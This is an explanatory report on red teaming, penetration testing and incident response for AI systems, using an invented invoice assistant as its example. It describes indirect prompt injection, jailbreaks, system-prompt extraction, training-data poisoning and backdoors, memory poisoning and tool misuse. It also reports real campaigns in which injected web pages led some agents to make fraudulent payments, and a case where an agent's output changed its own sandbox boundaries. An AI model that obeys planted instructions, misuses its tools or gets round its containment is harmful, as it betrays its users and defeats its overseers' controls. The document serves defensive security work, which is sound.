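# Security testing and incident response for AI systems

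## What security testing of an AI system involves

Security testing of an AI system means attacking the system, with its owner's permission, to find out what a real attacker could do. Incident response begins when a real attack succeeds, and involves stopping the harm, finding the cause, restoring service and telling the people who need to know. Both practices come from computer security, where they are decades old. They need some rethinking for AI because an AI system is built around a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from code that a programmer could correct.

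An AI security incident is an event that harms the system's confidentiality (who can see its data), integrity (whether its data and behaviour are what they should be) or availability (whether it works when people need it), or that turns the system against its users. Inaccuracy alone is a separate subject. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves out failures that happen without an adversary.

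### The parts of an AI system

A large language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. Other software acts on that text, for example by opening a mailbox or moving money. "AI system" here therefore means the model together with the software, data, instructions and permissions used with it.

Suppose a company runs an *invoice assistant*. It reads the invoices that suppliers email, compares them with purchase orders, drafts payments for a clerk to approve, and answers suppliers' questions. It is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps.

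| Part | In the invoice assistant | What an attacker might reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that an outside provider hosts | Its training data, before delivery; its behaviour, through anything it takes in |
| Standing instructions (the "system prompt") | The company's text on how to treat invoices and what to keep private | The text itself; its hold over the model's behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | Purchase orders, contracts and emails that the software fetches into the model's input | The wording of any document an outsider can write or edit; documents the current user has no right to see |
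| Memory | Notes on each supplier that carry over between sessions | Later sessions, through a false note |
| Tools | Functions that search the accounts, draft a payment or send mail | Those functions, with values of the attacker's choosing |
| Permissions | The account under which the tools run, and the clerk's approval | Everything that account may read or change |

An AI system's permissions largely determine how much damage an attack can do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, the worst case is whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Two invoice assistants may share the same model and the same weakness, but an attacker could steal far more through one that can send payments than through one that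 can only draft them.

Retrieval and tools also need their own access rules, which a tester can check without involving the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends querying the document index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a document that a user is not allowed to see, the test has failed even if the model does not use it, because the data has already crossed the access boundary. For tools, the guide recommends sending crafted calls directly to the layer that grants access, because an attacker who can override the system prompt can bypass any rule that exists only there.

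Testing each component separately is not enough. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that secure components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. The second point is important for AI systems because the model is often the insecure component.

### Adversarial tests, penetration tests and benchmarks

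Adversarial testing, also called AI red teaming, is any test in which the tester tries to make the system fail as an attacker would. A tester of the invoice assistant might plant instructions in an invoice (indirect prompt injection) and check whether the bank account on the draft payment changes. One success shows that the failure is possible in that configuration, but a run of failed attempts shows much less because it covers only the attacks the tester thought of. Vassilev and colleagues describe this pattern in research on defences, which often look very powerful at first but soon fail against a type of attack that nobody had tried on them.

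Penetration testing is a form of adversarial testing in which authorised testers try to break into a defined system within a limited time and document each weakness they find. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* collects seven definitions, several of which describe assessors who work under specific constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. According to one of them, most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access together than any would alone. For the invoice assistant, a combination might be a mail filter that lets through a stranger's attachment and a payment function that never checks who owns the receiving account. A penetration test can prove that such a route exists and show the owner how to reproduce it, but failing to find another in the time available does not prove that none exists. Testers who keep to conventional targets such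 as servers and passwords also learn nothing about the model's behaviour.

Benchmarking means running a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method so that people can compare models, or versions of one model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

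Some benchmarks consist of attacks, so the categories of testing overlap. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use such collections. The paper distinguishes ordinary benchmarks, which measure accuracy or task performance, from red-teaming datasets, whose prompts are meant to provoke failure. AdvBench, a widely used red-teaming dataset, contains 500 adversarial strings. A good score shows that a model withstands those strings, but not that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to its defences. The score also doesn't measure the security of the invoice assistant's tools and permissions, which the compilers of AdvBench never saw.

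*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how automated attack methods have blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking, so that researchers disagree about what red teaming can show. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, keeps the two separate in its guidance on evaluations. The guidance does not cover red-team testing, even when a tester can automate it, as with tests of whether a model refuses a request. A reader of a test report can usually tell which kind of test was run by checking whether anyone chose the attacks for that particular system. If nobody did, the result is a benchmark score, even if the report calls it red teaming.

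### Two meanings of "red teaming"

The term is also ambiguous in a second way, which matters more for incident response. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. It defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attack, under real-world conditions, on an organisation's missions or business processes, which assesses the organisation as well as its systems. The exercise involves defenders, called the "blue team". NIST's description of the *Red Team Blue Team Approach* says they typically have to defend against attacks over a significant period in a realistic operational setting.

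A company that has "red-teamed" its invoice assistant may have spent a week getting the model to give forbidden answers, or a month sending doctored invoices to see whether anyone in accounts or security noticed. Only the second test provides evidence about how the company would cope with an attack.

The history of the phrase "red teaming" explains how it came to cover both. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. Separately, machine-learning researchers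 have spent more than a decade studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model misjudge them, so that a classifier takes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The two traditions came together publicly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Product teams can now work from published manuals, such as the eight-phase one listed on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page.

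AI red teaming and cyber red teaming overlap but have not fully merged. Sinha and colleagues draw on an earlier review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. No cyber paper recorded a team exploiting an AI component. No AI paper reported pre-engagement work (agreeing the terms of a test), scanning for weaknesses or exploiting the conventional software. Papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously. Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, since attackers exploit the weakest part of a system whether or not it involves AI. Opponents want separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty programmes, and worry that the habits of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a young field. For a deployed product like the invoice assistant, the case for joint teams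 looks stronger, because a thief who wants the company's money would use either kind of weakness.

Majumdar and colleagues criticize companies for mostly testing models they have already built. Red teaming began as a way to challenge plans, and they argue that a red team should be involved early enough to ask whether an assistant needs access to payments at all.

### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

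**The same input can give different outputs.** A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an instruction planted in an invoice works one time in fifty. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing the problem, but an attacker who sends 200 invoices containing the instruction has about a 98% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

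OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to run each attack several times, using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system, and to report the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) instead of a single pass or fail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that this rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible, and suggests repeated runs to get an approximate value.

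The same randomness makes incidents harder to investigate. Investigators may replay the invoice involved and see the assistant handle it correctly, but that doesn't rule out the invoice as the cause. They need telemetry from the time of the incident, including the inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and actions. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, and paying attention to failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts leave traces there.

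**Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text.** A company's instructions, a clerk's question and a supplier's invoice all become part of one sequence of tokens, from which the model predicts what comes next. SQL injection is a similar problem, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the visitor's entry as a command, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give the company's instructions priority. David C nonetheless thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely fix the vulnerability, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges.

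A tester has to treat all text that enters the system as a possible means of attack, including documents, tool results and messages from other agents. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending the test document through the real intake pipeline and first confirming that the system retrieves it. Pasting the text straight into the prompt would skip the filters, and the tester couldn't tell a pipeline failure from a model failure.

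Responders may be dealing with an attacker who never logged in, used malware or stole a password, and only placed a sentence in an invoice. That sentence can affect the assistant again for as long as it remains in the document store, the search index, a cache or the assistant's memory. Deleting the original file may not remove the copies, so the OWASP guide includes a test of whether it does.

**A flaw in learned behaviour often has no patch.** An ordinary vulnerability usually comes from a specific mistake, such as a missing check, and a small code change removes it. A model has no such line to change, and it is often hard to work out why it failed. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial examples against image classifiers, where over a decade of study has brought little progress on robustness. They acknowledge that ordinary computing also has flaws that can't be fully fixed. Spectre, a class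 of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. The industry patches known exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and layers its defences. Sinha and colleagues recommend much the same for AI.

A successful attack on the model is best treated as one example of a class of attacks. Blocking the wording of one malicious invoice therefore fixes very little, and a retest needs new variants of the attack.

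During an incident, responders cannot count on getting a corrected model quickly, or at all. The deployer, the company that put the assistant to use, usually cannot change the provider's model. Responders therefore have to contain the incident from outside the model, for example by withdrawing the payment tool or disconnecting the mailbox, and someone must have built the controls for this beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly suggest designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. David C goes further, saying that a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

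The software around the model still needs security testing. A payment function that fails to check its caller, for example, has an ordinary bug that a patch will fix.

### The cycle of work

The work is a repeating cycle of planning, testing, measuring, repairing, preparing, responding and reporting. Planning produces a threat model and rules of engagement. The threat model states who might attack, what they can reach and know, and what they want, and the rules of engagement are the written limits of the test. Testers then attack both the conventional software and the model's behaviour, and measure how often they succeed. Repair includes a retest. Because some weaknesses will remain after every repair, the organisation also prepares and rehearses a response plan, so that people know who may switch off which parts of the system when an attack succeeds. The organisation reports the facts to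 the provider, to affected customers and, where the law requires it, to the authorities.

Testing is a cycle because the system keeps changing. Srivastava and colleagues stress that red teaming cannot be a one-time effort, especially after a structural change to the application. For the invoice assistant, a new tool or a new source of documents would count as a structural change. Incidents also lead to new tests. If an invoice fooled the assistant in March, April's tests should include that invoice and a few dozen variations.

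## The attacks that testing has to cover

A published list of attacks keeps a test from depending on what one team remembers. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a sensible first choice because it sorts attacks by facts a tester can establish: the kind of model, whether the attack happens during training or once the model is in use, and what the attacker wants, knows, and can reach or change.

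NIST's taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An attack on either kind can compromise availability, integrity or privacy. NIST uses "privacy" for what most security staff would call confidentiality, covering secrets about the model as well as personal data. For generative models, NIST adds misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions and obtains forbidden output. A misuse attack may harm other people while leaving the system's data and service intact.

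In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but testers use white-box ones to learn how bad the worst case is. Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection because attacks often transfer, which means an attacker can develop one on a substitute model and then use it on the real target.

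The table sets out the main types. Its last column is the shakiest, since several of these attacks leave very little to notice.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the victim loses | When it happens | What a defender might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input that the model judges | A correct decision on that input | In use | Human reviewers disagreeing with the model; runs of near-identical inputs |
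| Data poisoning | Part of the training data, or documents the system stores | General accuracy, or correct behaviour on chosen inputs | Training and later updates | Falling accuracy if the attack is crude; otherwise often nothing |
| Privacy attack on training data | Queries to the model | Facts about the people or records in the data | In use | An odd volume or pattern of queries |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | The secrecy of the model's design and parameters | In use | An odd volume or pattern of queries |
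| Poisoned model | A model that the victim obtains from someone else | Correct behaviour when a trigger appears | Before delivery | A file that does not match the publisher's fingerprint |
| Direct prompting | The attacker's own conversation with the system | The developer's restrictions, hidden instructions, private data in the input | In use | Suspicious prompts in the logs; output that repeats the system prompt |
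| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the system reads | The user's data, money or service | In use | Actions that nobody asked for |
| Poisoned memory | Content that an agent saves | Correct behaviour in later sessions | In use, with a delay | A saved note with no legitimate origin |
| Tool misuse | Text that influences an agent's choice of action | Whatever the agent's permissions cover | In use | Tool calls that do not fit the user's request |

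### Models that classify or predict

Suppose that the company with the invoice assistant also runs a model that scores each incoming invoice for fraud. A thief who wants a false invoice to pass might use evasion, which means giving the model an adversarial example. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can use optimisation to look for the smallest change that moves the input into the desired class. An attacker who can see only the model's answers can search by trial and error, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000 queries. The change can also be physical. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

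Attackers outside the laboratory have used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for US state benefit agencies with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In a later case, prosecutors said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers who went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. A test plan made up only of mathematically optimised inputs would have missed all of these attacks, including those that are arguably closer to ordinary fraud than to attacks on machine learning.

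Evasion is hard to detect as it happens. The taxonomy cites a theoretical result showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as classifying them correctly, so a detector placed in front of a weak model tends to have the same weakness. The phishing case suggests a more modest approach, in which the model passes uncertain inputs to people.

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's training data. The crudest version ruins the whole model. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and it began to block real messages. An owner who tracks the filter's accuracy will usually notice such an attack. Targeted poisoning changes the model's decision on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning teaches it to misbehave only when a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Neither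 attack changes ordinary accuracy figures much. Defenders can try to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, but most such methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern, and attackers now use triggers that vary with the input.

The known real cases all involve models that kept learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which then misclassified the family. The invented fraud model would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if the company retrained it every month on the invoices its clerks had approved. A thief could spend six months sending small, harmless invoices that resemble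 the large false one planned for later.

An attacker can carry out privacy attacks just by querying the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by exploiting the model's tendency to make smaller errors on examples it was trained on. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Reconstruction attacks recover the content of records, and property inference recovers facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of people with some sensitive attribute.

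The queries may look like normal use, so testers tend to measure the leak directly rather than rely on catching the attacker. The main formal protection is differential privacy. A training method is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε gives a strong guarantee but reduces accuracy, and organisations often accept a large one. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, which allows a factor of about 330 million, so the guarantee alone offers almost no protection. Actual leakage may be much lower, since the formula describes the worst case. NIST therefore also recommends auditing, in which the developer plants invented records ("canaries") in the training data and then attacks the finished model to see whether they can be recovered.

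Model extraction also works through queries, but the target is the model itself. Attackers rarely recover an exact copy, but they may get an imitation that performs about as well, or some piece of the design. Researchers have extracted one layer of the parameters, up to symmetries, from commercial language models using only the public interface. Extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because someone with a good copy can develop white-box attacks on it in private. Query limits and alarms for suspicious queries help against casual attackers, but a well-funded attacker can get around both. Differential privacy does not help, because it protects the training data and not the model.

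### Poisoned data and models in the supply chain

Generative models have longer supply chains. One company gathers text from the web, another trains a model on it, a third adapts the model, and a fourth puts it into a product, so a weakness introduced at the start can reach thousands of systems. No single organisation controls all the training data. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace the content that developers will download from it. Publishers can counter this by issuing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of each file, which lets downloaders detect changed content but doesn't protect them from material that was already malicious when the publisher first collected it.

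An attacker can also publish a poisoned model and wait for others to build on it. Researchers have planted backdoors that survived later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and others that survived safety training. A user who downloads such a model cannot read its parameters the way a programmer reads source code. Users also often shrink a model by storing its parameters at lower precision, which is called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model looked benign at full precision but became harmful after quantisation by a standard method. Testers should therefore test the version that will run.

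### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until recently, research on poisoning during pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) measured the attacker's share of the data as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe. In one earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens of poisoned text and get all of it collected.

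Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters at all. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount for their size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset, and trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

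The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly uninteresting, but the team could measure it without further training. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked almost equally well at both proportions, although one was about twenty times the other.

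To check whether this was a quirk of the set-up, the team taught a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Packing more of them into each training batch made the attack somewhat less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer learning steps on poisoned text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave a similar result.

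Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant, and earlier work on that question is inconclusive. In the Pythia experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours tested were simple, and something like "approve payments to this account" might take many more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so any claim about much bigger models is an extrapolation. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters, which Souly and colleagues assumed would happen.

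Even so, if the required number of poisoned documents stays roughly constant as datasets grow, poisoning gets easier with scale, because an attacker has more places to leave 250 documents. Deployers can do little about a provider's pretraining data, but they control their own fine-tuning data. If the company fine-tuned its invoice assistant on old correspondence, its suppliers would have written part of the training set.

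### Attacks through the prompt

In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user. The best-known form is the jailbreak, an attempt to make the model do what its developer has forbidden. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why jailbreaks work. Training gives a model conflicting objectives, so a request can set its tendency to follow instructions against its tendency to refuse harmful ones. Safety training also covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form that its safety training never included. Attackers find such requests by hand, by mathematical search or by having another model write and refine them. The last method needs only query access, and testers use it too.

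Attackers have also used direct prompting to extract fragments of training data, the system prompt and private documents that the software had placed in the model's input. In one study, a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some models. Attackers tend to extract more from larger models and when they already know more. Defenders have some advantages, since the attacker usually has an account, the system logs every attempt, and software can compare each answer with the system prompt before releasing it.

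Indirect prompt injection takes away most of those advantages. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document without ever touching the system, and the victim is usually the system's legitimate user. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may not require the user to type anything. An assistant that processes mail as it arrives will read the malicious message by itself.

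Planted instructions can cause any of the losses in NIST's scheme. They can keep a system busy with pointless work or stop it using its search function. They can also make it summarise a source wrongly, hide a source, recommend a fraudulent site or send private data to an attacker's address. Researchers have described a self-spreading version in which an email assistant forwards the malicious message to everyone in the user's address book. In experiments on systems with retrieval, a single document in the database has been enough to steer answers, so injection and data poisoning overlap in these systems.

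The attacker can hide the instructions from a person viewing the page, and may split them across several sources. The user may see only a plausible answer. Defenders often have the best chance of catching the attack by comparing the user's request with the actions recorded in the logs. For example, a clerk might ask for a summary of an invoice, and the assistant might change a supplier's bank details.

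### Memory, tools and agents

The NIST taxonomy covers agents in only a few paragraphs, and in March 2025 it described research on agent security as still at an early stage. Its main point about agents is that they inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, with worse consequences, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can run code or take data from wherever the agent is working.

Memory lets an attack persist across sessions and can delay the damage. If a doctored email led the invoice assistant to save a note that a supplier had changed banks, a payment might go to the wrong account weeks later, in a session that contained nothing suspicious. Testing one conversation at a time would miss this. Invicti, which sells application-security testing, adds some new entry points for attacks in its commentary on the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of risks, such as instructions hidden in images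 or audio and each new connection to an outside tool.

Tool misuse doesn't require a flaw in the tool. The agent calls a legitimate function with legitimate credentials, but for an attacker's purposes. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar Security, said in a June 2026 talk that this undermines some familiar controls (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Security teams often restrict software to a list of approved commands. Fogel said that the list had made some attacks easier because it already included the commands the attacker needed, and that in other attacks the agent's output had changed the boundaries of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

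Fogel also drew on a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The invoice assistant has all three, since it holds contracts, reads suppliers' mail and writes back. Meta's related "rule of two" would allow an agent at most two of these properties in any session without human approval. This seems a sound way to decide which agents to test first, but it does not guarantee safety. Fogel said researchers had already shown attacks that worked with only two of the properties.

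### Evidence from real attackers

For several years, most examples of indirect prompt injection came from researchers. In 2026, several organisations searched for it on the live web and found it, though most of them have a commercial interest in the results.

In March, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on injections in its own telemetry, including the first case it had observed of a page trying to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In April, the security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites, which Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presented as proof that attackers were already using the technique. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give access to paid services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild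 Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Ten examples show that these attacks exist, but not how common they are. Sewani told the magazine that the impact grows with the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk.

The most detailed cases come from a July report by ThreatLabz, the research group at Zscaler, which sells web security. Mascellino (2026) summarises the report in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In one campaign, a fake documentation page told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker in cryptocurrency. In the other, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real DeBank site. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them.

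ThreatLabz then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The campaigns were real, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, and the account includes no count of victims.

Google ran the widest search, and its findings were less alarming. Its researchers looked for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive that Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* puts at two to three billion pages a month. They left social media for a separate study. The search returned an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. After filtering, SecurityWeek reports, there were harmless pranks, attempts to keep AI agents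 away, search-engine manipulation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. A small number tried to extract data. Google saw few advanced attacks of the kind that researchers had published in 2025. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes its conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale". Google's interests are mixed, since it sells security services as well as the assistants that such attacks would target. Its method could also miss attacks that didn't match a known pattern or that arrived by private email.

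*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common the technique is, and how and why people use it. The paper notes that site owners and ordinary contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions, which is one reason raw counts of "injections" mean so little.

OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real AI security incidents for its new list of risks, and kept prompt injection in first place even though few of those incidents involved it. Invicti reports that OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that defenders' work has kept it down. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried or if victims had not recognised the attacks, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Testing still has to cover prompt injection, because people with criminal aims are placing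 injections where agents will read them. How often they succeed and how much they take are still largely unknown.

### NIST, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Three public catalogues cover this ground, and organisations sometimes treat them as rivals. They do different jobs.

NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) defines classes of attack, so a team can use it to check that it hasn't missed one, and testers and clients can use the same terms. It is also the slowest to change. NIST's page still lists the March 2025 edition as final, with a note from that June about an error awaiting correction, so the taxonomy predates most of the work on agents.

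MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. It covers tactics (an attacker's immediate aims), techniques (the ways of achieving them) and countermeasures, with case studies. Testers can use it to assemble a realistic sequence of attack steps and cite precedents for each. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, onto ATLAS and looked for the techniques that attackers could not do without. Blocking one of those techniques blocks many attacks at once. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends the catalogue for threat modelling because it found that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or reduce the exercise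 to ticking boxes.

ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The training body EC-Council has since given figures of 57 case studies and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so a test report should state which release the testers used. Each technique also has a maturity rating for the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for instance, means that someone has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting. A team with two weeks for a test can use the ratings to decide which techniques to leave out.

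ATT&CK, MITRE's older and broader catalogue of computer intrusions, now overlaps with ATLAS. Version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), added techniques that focus on AI or use it. A team that tests both the model and the software around it will need both catalogues.

The OWASP lists are for setting priorities. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August, for developers, architects and security managers. According to SC Media, prompt injection ranks first, followed by leaks of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than is safe), supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, and unlimited use of resources. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the system prompt, flaws in the databases used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output. Misinformation needs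 no attacker, so the list is wider than NIST's subject in that respect.

The ten categories are the same as in the 2025 edition, though Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that eight changed rank and one has a new name. Excessive agency rose to third place. Michael Bargury of the agent-security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, considers it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly. Zenity has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and security companies sponsor the OWASP project. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers autonomous systems, and anyone testing an agent should use both lists.

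A doctored invoice that changes the bank account on a draft payment would appear in all three catalogues. NIST would classify it as indirect prompt injection, an integrity violation by someone who controls a resource that the system reads. OWASP would list it under prompt injection, and under excessive agency if the assistant could send the money without a clerk. In ATLAS it would be a series of techniques, from getting the document into the mailbox to the final tool call. None of the three catalogues establishes how likely the attack is or how much loss the company should accept. NIST deliberately leaves that decision out of its taxonomy because the answer depends on the organisation and on what it has connected to the model.

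## Planning a test: scope, testers and permission

A company with three weeks and two testers cannot try everything in the catalogues, so planning means choosing what to test and then getting written permission to test it.

### Starting from the worst outcome

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team plans its work. Microsoft set up the team in 2018, and between 2021 and October 2024 the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Its threat model breaks an attack into five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that lets them work, and the impact. For the invoice assistant, the actor could be a thief who can email the company, and the technique could be an instruction hidden in an invoice. The weakness would be that the model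 does not reliably separate instructions from data, and the impact would be a payment to the thief's account.

The team starts planning from impact, the last part of the threat model. It decides what damage would matter and works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. Bullwinkel and colleagues find this more likely to produce useful results than starting from a list of attacks. The plan also depends on what the model can do. A small model that cannot read a certain encoding will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing that attack wastes time. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. How the model is used matters at least as much, because the same model can do far more harm summarising patients' records than helping someone write fiction.

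The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) suggests ranking the harms in a workshop. The person planning the attacks explains which parts of the system look dangerous and why. Data scientists and security staff judge whether each attack is feasible and how far the damage would spread, and managers then estimate what the damage would cost the business. The group keeps the scenarios that are most likely to succeed or would do the most damage. The institute also recommends including people who work in the field, such as doctors and pharmacists for a medical system. For the invoice assistant, that means an accounts clerk, who may be the only participant who knows that suppliers often change their bank details by email.

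### Which parts, and which attackers

The Japanese institute wants the scope to cover the whole system, because the software around a model can be insecure even when the model itself is well tested and runs on a provider's servers. Its example scenarios test whether a malicious instruction can reach the model, whether the model then produces harmful output, and whether that output gets past later checks and does damage. Testing the model alone would show only whether it produces harmful output.

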